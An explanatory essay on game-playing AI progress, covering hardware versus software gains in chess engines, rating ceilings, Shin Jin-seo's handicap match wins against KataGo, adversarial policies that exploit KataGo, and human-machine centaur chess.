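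Their unit for chess, positions examined per second, also depends on software. Recent versions of Stockfish evaluate positions with a small neural network, and after each move they recalculate only the part of the network that the move affects. When the developers switched this shortcut off, the same processor examined 0.70 million positions a second instead of 1.29 million, and the engine lost about 68 points, according to *Useful data*, a collection of the project's test results. On a chart of positions per second, the shortcut would look like 85% more computing power.

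Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found an older example of the same confusion. In 1991 Levy and Newborn estimated that each extra turn of search added 200 rating points. As support, they noted that the best programs had gained 200 points for each extra turn that hardware made possible between 1978 and 1989. This supports their estimate only if software improvements contributed almost nothing over those eleven years.

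The 2008 jump on the Swedish rating list also had two causes. AI Impacts notes that the association introduced faster computers around the time a new engine, Rybka 3, took the lead. Other lists that kept their hardware also jumped when Rybka 3 appeared, so the engine must have caused part of the rise. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points, and the jump there was larger than on the other lists by roughly the same amount. Grace concluded that hardware could account for about half of all progress in chess, but called the estimates very noisy.

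### A modern engine on old machines

Running new software at the speed of old hardware can separate the effects of hardware and software. Hippke (2020) did this in *Measuring hardware overhang* with Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016. "Hardware overhang" means that computers are already fast enough for a task but the software isn't yet good enough. Hippke limited the number of positions the engine could examine and ran 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, slowed-down versions of it and several older engines. Hippke then used old benchmark results to find which computers could have examined that many positions in the same time.

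Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 on 2019 hardware and still about 3,000 at the speed of a 1997 home computer. To reach Kasparov's level of 2,850, it needed a machine that could carry out 68 million instructions a second, and a version of the Intel 486 desktop processor introduced in 1994 could carry out 70 million. With this software, an ordinary computer could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did it with 480 special-purpose chips. Hippke estimated that better software was equivalent to a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computing power, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

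The dates could be wrong by up to two years and the computing power by up to 50%, which is little compared with a factor of 100. Memory is a more serious concern, because Hippke slowed the engine down but left it with a modern amount of memory. Engines use memory to store positions they have already examined. In Stockfish's own tests of a later version, cutting this store from 256 megabytes to 1 weakened the engine by 95 points in games with four minutes a side. If Stockfish 8 lost as much, a machine less than twice as fast would probably make up the difference, since doubling its speed at that level adds well over 100 points.

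Another likely error works in the opposite direction. Games between versions of the same engine tend to exaggerate the difference in strength, so the slowed versions may have been stronger than their ratings suggest.

### An old engine on new machines

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked for a test of old chess engines on new machines. He distinguished three sources of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Running a new engine on an old machine mainly measures the gain from better software. Running an old engine on a new machine also reveals the gain from adaptation, because the old engine may be unable to make good use of the extra speed.

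In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) matched Rebel 6, a leading engine of the mid-1990s, against Stockfish 13. Rebel lost all of the first 1,000 games, so Hippke could not calculate a rating difference. Hippke then rented a faster machine and ran another 1,911 games. Rebel drew 18 and lost the rest, which put it 941 rating points behind, with a margin of error of 63.

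Stockfish 13 had a rating of 3630 at this speed, so Rebel's was about 2689. In 1996 the Swedish association had rated Rebel 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. Hardware therefore accounts for 274 of the 1,215 points between Rebel on the old machine and Stockfish on the new one, or 23%, and software accounts for the other 77%. Rebel examined about 200 times as many positions per move on the new machine as it had in 1996, so it gained about 119 points per tenfold increase, half the slope of the fitted line.

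These shares are rough, partly because the ratings come from different lists. If Rebel's old rating was 100 points too high, as the Swedish association's later correction suggests, hardware contributed 374 points out of 1,315, or 28%. The match also allowed only about two seconds a move, much less than in the tournament games that produced its 1996 rating. With equal thinking time, Rebel would have gained more from the new machine.

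A handicap match avoids the problem of comparing rating lists. Rebel, examining 16 million positions a move, was about as strong as Stockfish 13 examining 20,000. By this measure, about 25 years of software progress had the same effect as searching 800 times as many positions.

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider did the same kind of swap with programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true. They compared 20-year-old programs on new computers with modern programs on 20-year-old computers. Better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware.

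### Correcting a 70–30 estimate

Before running the Rebel test, Hippke had made a quick estimate, in the discussion under Christiano's question, that 70% of the progress over 25 years came from computing power and 30% from algorithms. The calculation behind this estimate covered only about eight years. By that calculation, Stockfish gained 700 points on constant hardware, and 400 times as much computing power added 375 points, at a rate of 70 points per doubling.

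The 700 points are the gain from software, so the labels were swapped, as Hippke agreed when another commenter asked. The figure of 375 points is also wrong, because multiplying computing power by 400 takes about 8.6 doublings, which at 70 points each gives 605 points.

The figure of 400 was far too high for a home computer. Hippke later compared good desktop processors from 2013 and 2021 and found that the newer one ran Stockfish about eight times as fast. Stockfish 3, from 2013, gained 189 points when given eight times the computing power. On an independent rating list, Stockfish 3 was 379 points behind Stockfish 13. The gap was larger in the Stockfish project's own tests, at 631 points, probably because those tests match versions of the same engine against each other.

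| Version of the estimate | Points from software | Points from hardware | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As posted, with the labels corrected | 700 | 375 | 65% |
| 400 times the computing power, 70 points per doubling | 700 | 605 | 54% |
| 8 times the computing power, 70 points per doubling | 700 | 210 | 77% |
| Independent rating gap and measured hardware gain | 379 | 189 | 67% |

The two versions differ by 379 points on equal hardware, and the gain from hardware adds another 189. Hardware therefore accounts for a third of the 568-point total. Hippke instead divided 189 by 379 and credited hardware with half the progress.

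This can be checked without ratings. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing power as Stockfish 13 to play equally well, so the software improvements were worth five doublings of computing power. Hardware provided three doublings over the same period, or three-eighths of the total. Both calculations rely on very fast games, and longer games might give a different split.

Hippke also concluded that software's share of the progress is larger over longer periods, rising from about 50% over ten years to 77% over 25. But the corrected ten-year figure is 67%, and given the uncertainty in the Rebel result, the remaining difference is too small to show much.

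### Recent gains on fixed hardware

Stockfish has kept improving without faster machines. In the project's tests with five seconds a side, version 15 was between 555 and 661 points stronger than version 7, depending on the set of openings. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates the versions at three time limits.

| Version | Released | Short games | Long games | Very long games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
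| 9 | February 2018 | 3083 | 3289 | 3397 |
| 11 | January 2020 | 3158 | 3383 | 3440 |
| 12 | September 2020 | 3326 | 3488 | 3530 |
| 14 | July 2021 | 3409 | 3556 | 3563 |
| 16 | June 2023 | 3515 | 3607 | 3621 |
| 18 | January 2026 | 3553 | 3627 | 3665 |

Over these eight years, the engine gained 59 points a year in short games and 34 in very long ones. These rates are similar to the historical average of 37.6 points a year for hardware and software together. The largest jump came with version 12, the first release to use a neural network to evaluate positions.

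The developers' figures are higher. The announcements for Stockfish 16, 17 and 18 report gains of up to 50, 46 and 46 points over the previous version, or up to 142 in all. The Index shows a rise of 92 points from version 15 to version 18 in short games, and only 22 in long ones. The developers report a further gain of up to 44 points for Stockfish 19.

Ratings at this level depend heavily on the test. With ten seconds a side, Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by 165 points in one set of openings and 108 in another. The project therefore also measures how much more thinking time the older version needs to match the newer one. Stockfish 14 needed about six times as much time in these short games and an estimated 16 times as much in games with one minute a side. The versions are about three years apart, whereas desktop processors took eight years to become eight times as fast.

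Part of the explanation is that newer versions examine fewer moves at each turn. From the starting position, Stockfish 10 examined about 7 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to look 20 turns ahead, 21 times as many for 30 turns, and 338 times as many for 49. If the number of positions grows by a factor about 11% smaller at each turn, the total after 49 turns is about 338 times smaller. The saving doesn't translate directly into playing strength, because version 17 may miss good moves among those it skips. But because the saving grows with depth, better software can become more valuable as hardware allows deeper searches.

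### Software that depends on hardware

The shares from these tests measure only the hardware that an engine uses while playing. Developing the software takes computing power too. The networks in Stockfish 18 were trained on over 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Testing even a small change takes a lot of computing, because a match of 50,000 games still leaves an error of about 1.5 points. Volunteers donate the computer time. On 1990s machines, the developers could have tried far fewer ideas.

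Neural networks also need reasonably fast machines to play well. In Hippke's 2020 test, Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on old hardware. Some larger networks wouldn't have run at all for lack of memory. A commenter on Christiano's question says that Stockfish's own network also needs more memory than a 1997 machine had. The sudden gain with Stockfish 12 therefore came from new software that earlier hardware couldn't have run.

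Another commenter argues that Go engines improved mainly because new hardware made neural networks practical, and that the search methods were already old. The commenter's example is KataGo, which reaches a strong amateur rank on a single processor core with one simulated line of play per move. Older engines can't reach that rank even on large clusters of computers. This is evidence that both software and hardware mattered, because KataGo's software lets it play better with far less computing power, but that software includes a network that took a great deal of computing power to train.

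New hardware can also require new software. Modern processors have many cores, but most chess engines before about 1996 could use only one or used several inefficiently. In Stockfish's tests, running on eight cores instead of one added 179 points, while eight times the thinking time on one core added 218. The engine gets most of the benefit of the extra cores only because programmers found a good way to divide the search among them.

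### Forecasting from hardware alone

In the match against Stockfish 13, Rebel was about 190 points below Carlsen's record rating, despite running on a machine about 25 years newer than its original one. Faster hardware didn't clearly put it ahead of the best human players, though it might have passed them with more time per move. Better software alone wouldn't have put a program ahead of them either, because even Stockfish 8 fell to a rating of about 1900 when Hippke slowed it enough.

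A forecast based on hardware alone should use the gain from hardware with the software held constant, which was about 120 points per tenfold increase in computing power in the Rebel test. The table again uses the example of a machine 300 points behind a human champion who gains 5 points a year. The last column also includes 20 points a year from software. If computing power doubles every two years, the machine then gains 38 points a year, close to the historical average.

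| Time for computing power to double | Years to crossover, hardware only | Years to crossover, with software |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | about 23 | about 9 |
| 4 years | about 74 | about 12 |
| 10 years | never | about 16 |
| No further growth | never | 20 |

A forecaster who ignored software would expect the machine to take 23 years instead of nine. One who used the fitted slope of 242 points would get about the right date if hardware and software both kept to their usual pace, but would overestimate the delay if only hardware slowed.

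The last column assumes that software keeps improving at the same pace when hardware slows. That may be too optimistic, because developers need a lot of computing power for training and testing. If computing power doubled only every ten years and software's contribution fell to 10 points a year as a result, the machine would take about 35 years to catch up.

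## What does a machine's rating lead fail to show?

These forecasts measure the gap between people and machines in rating points. A rating lead predicts the average result of games on equal terms, against the kinds of opponents a machine usually meets. It doesn't show how much better the machine could still get or how big a head start a person would need to beat it. It also gives little information about weaknesses that a prepared opponent could exploit.

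### Straight line or explosion?

The Elo ratings of chess programs rose in a roughly straight line over six decades. In *Singularity Skepticism 3*, a 2018 post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, the computer scientist Ed Felten defended using this trend as evidence that exponential growth in computing power can produce much slower growth in performance. Some readers had objected that a steady rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality.

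Progress in the same games can look exponential or appear to level off, depending on the measure. Felten describes an alternative scale, ExpElo, which exponentiates the Elo rating. Like the strength γ that Neumann and Gros used, it compares players by ratio, so a player with a 400-point Elo lead counts as ten times as strong. On this scale, the historical gain of 37.6 Elo points a year multiplies a program's strength by about 1.24 each year, doubling it every 3.2 years. But the program's expected score against a fixed opponent levels off.

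| Machine's Elo lead | Strength relative to the person | Machine's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 200 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 | 91% |
| 600 | 32 | 97% |
| 800 | 100 | 99% |

Felten prefers Elo because chess officials adopted it long before the debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation's skill classes are each 200 points wide. These reasons show that Elo is convenient for sorting human players, but not that equal steps in rating represent equal amounts of skill. The commenter Sami Liedes replied that we can learn only the order of the players from games, so any number attached to a player is arbitrary. This is slightly overstated, since ratings also predict scores, but Elo and ExpElo predict exactly the same scores. Felten accepted that the objection was arguably right for chess, but said that other tasks have a natural measure, such as the share of images that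 a recognition program gets wrong.

The choice between Elo and ExpElo can't change the date of a crossover, because whoever is ahead on one scale is also ahead on the other. It does change how the two trends look. If a champion gains 5 Elo points a year, the trend looks almost flat on an Elo chart, but on an ExpElo chart it grows exponentially, by about 3% a year.

### How high can a rating go?

Machines can't improve at a game forever, because nothing can beat perfect play. Felten uses error rates to estimate how far a player is from perfect play. Suppose a player makes a wrong move in 1% of positions and each game lasts 50 moves. That is one error every two games, so Felten assumes that half of the games contain none. Against a perfect opponent, the player breaks even in those games and at worst loses the rest, so it scores at least 25%. The perfect player's rating can therefore be at most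 about 191 points higher. If the errors fall at random, about 60% of games contain none, and the limit drops to about 145 points.

Felten put the perfect player's rating at around 3600, based on Regan's research into engine errors. Stockfish was then at about 3400 and engines were gaining about 50 points a year, so he expected progress to flatten within a few years. Progress has slowed, but in the Computer Chess Index's very long games, Stockfish still rose from 3563 in July 2021 to 3665 in January 2026, or about 23 points a year. Rating lists start from different levels, so 3665 doesn't by itself disprove a ceiling of 3600, but the continued gains show that engines had more room to improve than Felten thought.

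Others have put the ceiling higher. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, argues that chess is a draw with perfect play, so a strong enough player can always force a draw and no opponent can gain points from it. He puts this level at around 4000 but offers no calculation and calls the claim "somewhat provocative". A reader, jbuczyna, recalls calculating a ceiling of about 3800 around 2010 by extrapolating the rising share of draws as engines got stronger and had more time per move. jbuczyna now thinks 3700 might be slightly more accurate.

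Draws limit how large a rating difference can be. If a share D of the games ends in draws, even a player who wins all the others averages only 1 − D/2 points per game.

| Share of draws | Highest possible score | Largest possible Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 80% | 60% | 70 |
| 90% | 55% | 35 |
| 98% | 51% | 7 |

When top chess engines start from balanced positions, they draw most of their games. In the 2019 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, Stockfish beat Leela Chess Zero by 50½ to 49½, and 81 of the 100 games were draws. Even if one engine had won all 19 of the other games, its rating lead would have been only about 67 points. Organisers of engine matches now often start games from positions that clearly favour one side, and have each engine play both sides. This leads to more wins and larger rating differences between the same two programs, so the size of a lead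 depends partly on the openings.

The rating gap between an older and a newer version of Stockfish is smaller when both have more time to think, as one would expect if they were near perfect play. With more time, the older version probably makes fewer losing mistakes for the newer one to exploit. But the gap could also shrink while both are well below perfect play, if they share the same misjudgements and so fail to exploit each other's errors.

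Perfect play probably doesn't have a single rating, either. A perfect player never turns a won position into a draw or a drawn one into a loss, but a drawn position often has several moves that keep the draw. One perfect player might choose the move that is hardest for the opponent to answer, while another trades pieces. They would draw every game against each other, but the first would beat weaker opponents more often and earn a higher rating. The estimates of 3600, 3800 and 4000 therefore depend partly on who the opponents are and which drawing moves the perfect player chooses against them.

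One commenter on Felten's post suggested a more direct test, using endgame tablebases instead of ratings. These tables give the exact result of every position with seven or fewer pieces. Engines would play without access to them, and researchers would count how often the engines gave up half a point or more. This would measure how far engines are from perfect play, but only in endings.

Even the best human players would score very few points against a perfect player rated anywhere in this range. Carlsen at his peak would expect to score about 1.6 points in a hundred games against a perfect player rated 3600, and one point in about 600 games if the rating were 4000.

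### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

When one side wins almost every game, playing more games on equal terms does little to measure the gap. Giving the weaker side a head start that makes the games close measures it better. In Go's traditional handicap system, the weaker player takes Black and places two or more stones on the board before White's first move. Lantz describes a two-stone start as roughly equal to one extra move, since Black would normally have placed the first stone anyway.

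In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, took a two-stone head start in a three-game match against KataGo in Seoul. He had lost to the South Korean program HanDol in January 2019, aged 18, and Aju News quotes him as saying that his generation of professionals would find it difficult to win "even if they work hard". In an interview by 김 (2026), *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”*, Shin says the engine had felt like a wall. He chose the two stones himself and expected the match to be hard even with them.

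The Chinese technology site IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026) reports that Shin had five hours a game, followed by one 30-second overtime period. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and ran on four RTX 3090s, a consumer graphics card. It also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Engines can normally use an opponent's time to prepare replies.

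Shin started each game with an estimated lead of about 18 points of territory and a 99% chance of winning. In the first game, on 17 July, KataGo surprised him in the opening. His estimated chance began to fall after move 70, KataGo was ahead by move 102, and Shin resigned after 245 moves.

For the second game, on 19 July, Shin planned to leave KataGo less of the board to fight over. He steered the lower right corner into a very long standard sequence, a variation of the "flying knife". It ran until move 53 and filled almost a quarter of the board, and he kept most of his lead. He then answered a series of attacks and was still clearly ahead after move 150.

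At move 160, Shin cut off a group of white stones in the centre. This raised his lead from 6 points to 8 but lowered his estimated chance of winning from 99% to 98%, because the position had become more complicated. KataGo counterattacked, and the estimate fell as low as 89%. Shin said afterwards that he had thought for a while that he was losing, but he won by 4½ points after 290 moves and about 4 hours 50 minutes.

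KataGo chose a different opening for the third game, on 21 July, but Shin again avoided big fights. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), he attacked at move 80 and built a large area of influence from the top of the board to the centre, which he turned into territory. He won the game by 11½ points and the match by two games to one. He received 250 million won, including match fees, and a car.

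Engines learn to estimate winning chances from games against themselves, so a 99% estimate is roughly Black's chance of winning if the engine played both sides from that position. Shin lost one of three games that started at 99%. In the second game, his lead shrank from about 18 points to 6 before the estimate moved at all. An engine could safely win with either lead, but a person playing against KataGo is much safer with the larger one.

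### Why it wasn't an even match

The PC Gamer headline *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* leaves out the two-stone handicap. Shin told 김 that he didn't think he had won, and that games without a handicap were still too hard for people. But he had gained confidence that he could narrow the gap.

The time limits also favoured him, since he could spend many minutes on a difficult decision while KataGo had only 20 seconds. Lee Sedol described a similar effect in March 2026, Kim reports in *Can't stop AI in Go*. He had lost to an engine with a two-stone start, then "barely" won a later game with unlimited time for himself and 20 seconds a move for the engine. More time would probably have made KataGo stronger, though game programs tend to gain less from extra search the more they already do.

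Three games are also too few to show whether a two-stone handicap makes the sides equal. Shin would win at least two of the three about 22% of the time if his true chance of winning each game were 30%, and about 90% of the time if it were 80%.

Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* estimates the gap between Shin and KataGo by subtracting Shin's margins from his 18-point start. This gives KataGo an advantage of at least 18 points in the first game, 13½ in the second and about 7 in the third. The blog concludes that the gap depends on style and shrinks when the person avoids fights. That may be true, but the subtraction doesn't measure the gap well, because a player who is ahead will often give up a few points to make the win safer, and a player who is losing by a point may lose several more trying to recover.

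KataGo's style of play may also have been wrong for a handicap match. An engine that assumes the best reply to every move has little reason to set traps. This is sensible against an equal opponent, but an engine that starts well behind needs its opponent to make mistakes. According to Live in the Future, Shin said after the match that KataGo did not try unlikely gambits even when it was losing. An engine trained for handicap games might have beaten him from the same start.

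According to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, human players tend to assume that KataGo has already worked out the answer when it starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended. They may back down from fights they could have won.

### Other games with a head start

Shin's result stands out because earlier professionals had done badly with two stones. In January 2018, Fine Art, a program made by the Chinese company Tencent, gave Ke Jie, then one of the world's best players, a two-stone handicap and won in 77 moves. According to the International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P*, Fine Art won 30 of its 34 two-stone games against professionals that month. That 88% score corresponds to a lead of about 350 Elo points, even with the handicap.

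Li Qincheng beat Fine Art with a two-stone head start that November. But a commenter in *Li Qincheng beats FineArt taking 2 stones in TWT* (2018) believed that Black still gave White komi, the 7½ points that compensate White for moving second in an even game. If so, Li's head start was much smaller than Shin's.

A test in Seoul in April 2026 suggests a larger gap. Seven professionals each played one game against a program called GreenSpot, and the organisers changed the handicap by one stone after each result. According to Kosmo, the program ran on a single graphics card, and each player had five minutes plus three 30-second overtime periods. Participants in the forum discussion *Code Name* (2026) collected the results, which the table combines with those of the other matches.

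| Program and date | Stones given | Human wins |
|---|---|---|
| Fine Art, January 2018 | 2 | 4 of 34 |
| Fine Art, November 2018 | 2, possibly with komi | 1 of 1 |
| GreenSpot, April 2026 | 3 | 0 of 1 |
| GreenSpot, April 2026 | 4 | 1 of 1 |
| GreenSpot, April 2026 | 5 | 1 of 3 |
| GreenSpot, April 2026 | 6 | 2 of 2 |
| KataGo, July 2026 | 2 | 2 of 3 |

These figures don't mean that the gap shrank from five stones to two between April and July, because Shin is stronger than the typical professional and had hours to think. The player who lost with three stones ran out of time. A forum participant also wondered whether GreenSpot's developers had trained it to complicate the position and provoke mistakes, which would make it better at handicap games than its strength in even games suggests.

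Handicap stones also give a rough sense of how far people are from perfect play in Go. Another participant recalls a remark attributed to Go Seigen, one of the greatest players of the twentieth century. He supposedly said that against God, the result would be uncertain with two stones, he would be quite sure of winning with three, and he would bet his life on the game with four. If engines can beat professionals who start with five stones, his estimate was too optimistic, at least for ordinary professionals playing quickly.

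Chess has no such standard handicap, but the stronger side can start without a pawn or a piece. In 2016 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the world's top ten, played four games at various odds against the engine Komodo. He drew three and lost one, according to *The Reign of Ke Jie*. Komodo's score of 62.5% corresponds to a lead of about 89 Elo points despite the handicaps, although four games are too few for a precise estimate.

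The size of the handicap a chess engine can overcome depends on what its developers trained it to do, as well as on how well it plays even games. Ordinary engines struggled when they started without a knight, and many players thought no engine could beat a grandmaster that way, because the grandmaster could simply exchange pieces until the extra knight decided the game. Developers of Leela Chess Zero then trained special versions to play without a knight, a rook or a queen, and the knight version has beaten grandmasters in fast games. It succeeds partly by choosing moves that are objectively worse but hard to answer.

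### An engine that loses to weak opponents

A rating summarises average results, so a program can have a very high rating and still lose badly to one particular strategy. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They froze a copy of the Go program KataGo and trained a second program solely to beat it. During training, the second program could use KataGo's network to predict its reply to each move.

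An early attack got KataGo to end the game too soon under the scoring rules in use, and a simple patch stopped it. A later attack won by capturing stones. In Go, a player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo played as if the ring were safe until it could no longer be saved. The attack won more than 97% of games when KataGo ran at settings that make it stronger than any person.

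Deeper search made the attack less effective, but the adversary still won 72% of the games when KataGo examined ten million positions for each move. Search can correct a network's misjudgement only if it goes far enough ahead to reach the capture, and it may not explore those moves if the network rates the stones as safe.

The adversary beat KataGo but was not a good Go player, and human amateurs beat it easily. Elo ratings can't represent these results because they place all players on a single scale, while the results form a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. A 97% score against KataGo would put the adversary about 600 points above it, and KataGo is far above both amateurs and professionals, but the adversary's losses to amateurs would put it below them.

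People could also learn the adversary's strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied its games. He then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help during play, according to the *Financial Times* article *Man beats machine at Go in human victory over AI* (2023). Wang and colleagues report that he could win even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. Three years later, the best player in the world needed a two-stone head start to win by ordinary play.

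A program found KataGo's weakness by playing a huge number of games against a fixed copy, and Pelrine then learned the method, so the wins don't show that people understood Go better than KataGo. Kasparov and Kramnik had gained a similar but much smaller advantage by studying chess programs before their drawn matches. Machines still outplay people in ordinary games of Go, but that doesn't guarantee that a machine will beat every person who has prepared for it.

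KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with these rings to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others, training a new adversary against each. The adversary won 91% of its games against the version trained on the added positions. For the second defence, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training adversaries and training KataGo against them, and a new adversary still won 81% of its games. Finally, they trained a Go program with a different type of neural network, in case the design of KataGo's network caused the weakness. An adversary beat that program in 78% of games.

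The defences worked against some of the attacks they were built for, but most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring. This suggests that the programs had learned to recognise particular examples but not the general rule. A person who has seen the trick once can usually spot it elsewhere on the board.

It is less clear how vulnerable the strongest programs are in 2026. KataGo has continued to train since those tests, and an attack made for an older version may fail against a newer one. In March 2026, one participant in the *Code Name* discussion still listed exploiting "novel trivial weaknesses of the neural net" as a way for professionals to win handicap games. That is a player's guess, and Shin's victories don't test it, because he won by keeping the position simple and protecting his territory. Measuring the current version's vulnerability would require training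 a new adversary against it, as Tseng and colleagues did with earlier versions in 2024.

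## When does a human partner stop helping a machine?

Kellin Pelrine beat a program based on KataGo by surrounding a ring of stones that the program treated as safe. A person helping the program could have seen the danger and chosen a different move. So someone who would lose almost every ordinary game to an engine may still improve its results as a partner. Chess players have tried such partnerships since 1998, and the partnerships worked for some years.

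### From Advanced Chess to freestyle

In June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov played the grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both could use a computer during the games. *The Rise and Fall* describes it as the first match in "Advanced Chess", Kasparov's name for the format. In the freestyle tournaments that began in 2005, teams could combine people and engines as they liked.

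Two amateurs won the 2005 tournament, and Kasparov credited their method. *AI in Chess* (2026) quotes his conclusion that a weak player with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong player with a machine and a worse process. The Algorithmic Bridge similarly notes that the amateurs were unusually good at working with the computer, which supplied the chess skill they lacked.

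One tournament is weak evidence for a general rule, because teams can differ in their engines and hardware as well as their methods, and luck affects who finishes first. But the result suggests that a person didn't have to be a strong player to be a useful partner.

### What the person contributed

As of 2008, a person with a computer was generally better than a computer alone in a 90-minute game, according to Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big...*. The person could rule out moves that weren't worth the engine's time, compare several engines to see where their results differed, and predict an opposing program's opening moves and prepare a trap.

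Ruling out moves helps an engine for the same reason that faster hardware does. If a person correctly rules out half of the engine's work, the engine can spend twice as long on the rest. But extra computing power adds less strength to an engine that already searches deeply, so the same human help would have helped less as engines got faster, even if the person's judgement stayed as good. A person who ruled out the best move by mistake would also make the team play worse.

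Comparing engines requires a different skill. Suppose two engines disagree ten times in a game, and each is right five times. A team that always follows the same engine makes five good choices, while a person who picks the right engine seven times makes seven. The person only needs to know which engine is better in which kind of position, and doesn't have to find any moves. This knowledge loses its value when one engine becomes better in nearly all kinds of position. Marginal Revolution noted that programs have also taken over choosing between engines.

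A person can also suggest a move that the engine has rejected. Edwards (2023), in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, describes his 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian champion in correspondence chess, where players have days to choose a move and may use engines. On move 12, Edwards played a bishop move that engines rejected for days because it seemed to lose a knight. He had written a book about the bishop sacrifice that made the move work four moves later. The engines showed that he was winning only when he had them evaluate the position after the sacrifice.

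If the engine checks each suggestion before it is played, a person can be wrong nineteen times out of twenty and lose only time, while the twentieth idea may win the game. A person who simply overrules the engine must usually be right. Checking helps only if the engine sometimes misses a good move but can recognise it from positions later in the line.

### Lasting partnership or short transition?

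Like Kasparov, the economist Tyler Cowen drew an optimistic lesson from centaur chess. His book *Average Is Over* (2013) used it as a model for the future of work, in which people who are good at working with machines do well. On this view, a machine can be stronger than a person and still need a human partner.

In the comment that avturchin reposted, Gwern called it "very irresponsible" to encourage such complacency. By Gwern's estimate, the centaur period lasted barely a decade in chess, and would have been shorter if researchers hadn't dropped computer chess after Deep Blue. Gwern estimated that it lasted a year at most in Go. AlphaGo lost one game to Lee Sedol in March 2016 after badly misjudging the position, and a top professional might have caught that kind of mistake. Gwern thought a human partner would have been a liability by the time a later version, Master, beat Ke Jie in May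 2017.

Gwern's estimate for Go is based on the programs' strength, not on games played by human–machine teams. The later attacks on KataGo are also evidence against it. In 2023, a human partner who knew about the ring attack would probably have helped KataGo against the program trained to beat it, even if the same partner would have been useless against ordinary opponents.

Gwern calls the stage after superhuman "ultrahuman". A superhuman machine beats the best person but may still lose to the best person using the best tools. Once a machine is ultrahuman, no person can improve its results, so people are redundant. They become a liability only if they overrule the machine and are usually wrong, or make mistakes carrying out its choices.

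Writers disagree about when chess reached this stage. *AI in Chess* dates the end of the centaur era to about 2014. The Algorithmic Bridge reports Gwern's finding that the best teams were mostly drawing against the best engines by the end of 2015, but it puts the end of the era at 2020. By these dates, the centaur period lasted 16 to 22 years from Kasparov's match in 1998. "Barely a decade" is accurate only if the period is counted from the freestyle tournaments to 2014 or 2015.

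Cowen also came to doubt that the partnership would last. According to Business Insider, he wrote in a post that teams were losing their advantage over engines and asked, "what are humans still good for?" Business Insider also reports Regan's finding that centaurs had played many of the best games of all time, but that engines playing alone were surpassing them.

Freestyle chess results can't show when human partners stopped helping engines, because organisers ended the tournaments while the value of a human partner was still changing. The late draws between teams and engines are also ambiguous. They may mean that the human contributed nothing, as The Algorithmic Bridge infers, or that the opposing engine was too close to perfect play to lose, however good the person's ideas were.

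A commenter on avturchin's post objected that games with limited options and full information are a poor guide to everything else people do. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov had generalised from the same games when they liked the conclusion. The complaint about consistency is fair, but it doesn't show that either generalisation is sound.

### The record of correspondence chess

Correspondence chess has a longer record of people playing with engines. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows players to use them, and in several recent world championship finals each player had 50 days for every ten moves.

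In ICCF's *World Championship 18 Final*, played from 2003 to 2005, 34 of the 105 games had a winner. In the *World Championship 24 Final*, which began in 2009, 35 of the 136 games had a winner, including three decided by default. In the *World Championship 29 Final*, played from 2015 to 2018, only 13 of the 136 games had a winner.

Later totals of decisive games are misleading without some detail. The 32nd final had 17 decisive games, but one player, Steffen Bock, lost 13 of them. A participant in the forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* checked a couple of Bock's losses with Stockfish and found that the final positions were level, so Bock may have lost for reasons unrelated to the quality of his moves.

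All ten wins in the 33rd final occurred because Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion, died suddenly, according to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025). The ten winners drew all their other games and shared the title. According to Tani's 2026 report of the same title, 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished as of August 2026, all of them in draws.

The table leaves out the three defaults, all of Bock's games and the ten wins that followed Dronov's death.

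| Final | Games counted | Decisive games | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18th, 2003–2005 | 105 | 34 | 32% |
| 24th, from 2009 | 133 | 32 | 24% |
| 29th, 2015–2018 | 136 | 13 | 10% |
| 32nd, 2020–2022 | 120 | 4 | 3% |
| 33rd, 2022–2025 | 126 | 0 | 0% |
| 34th, from 2024 (unfinished) | about 57 | 0 | 0% |

Dronov won three finals between 2010 and 2018, which suggests that some teams of player and computer were better than others. Such differences now rarely affect the result, though the 34th final may still produce a winner, since the hardest games probably take longest.

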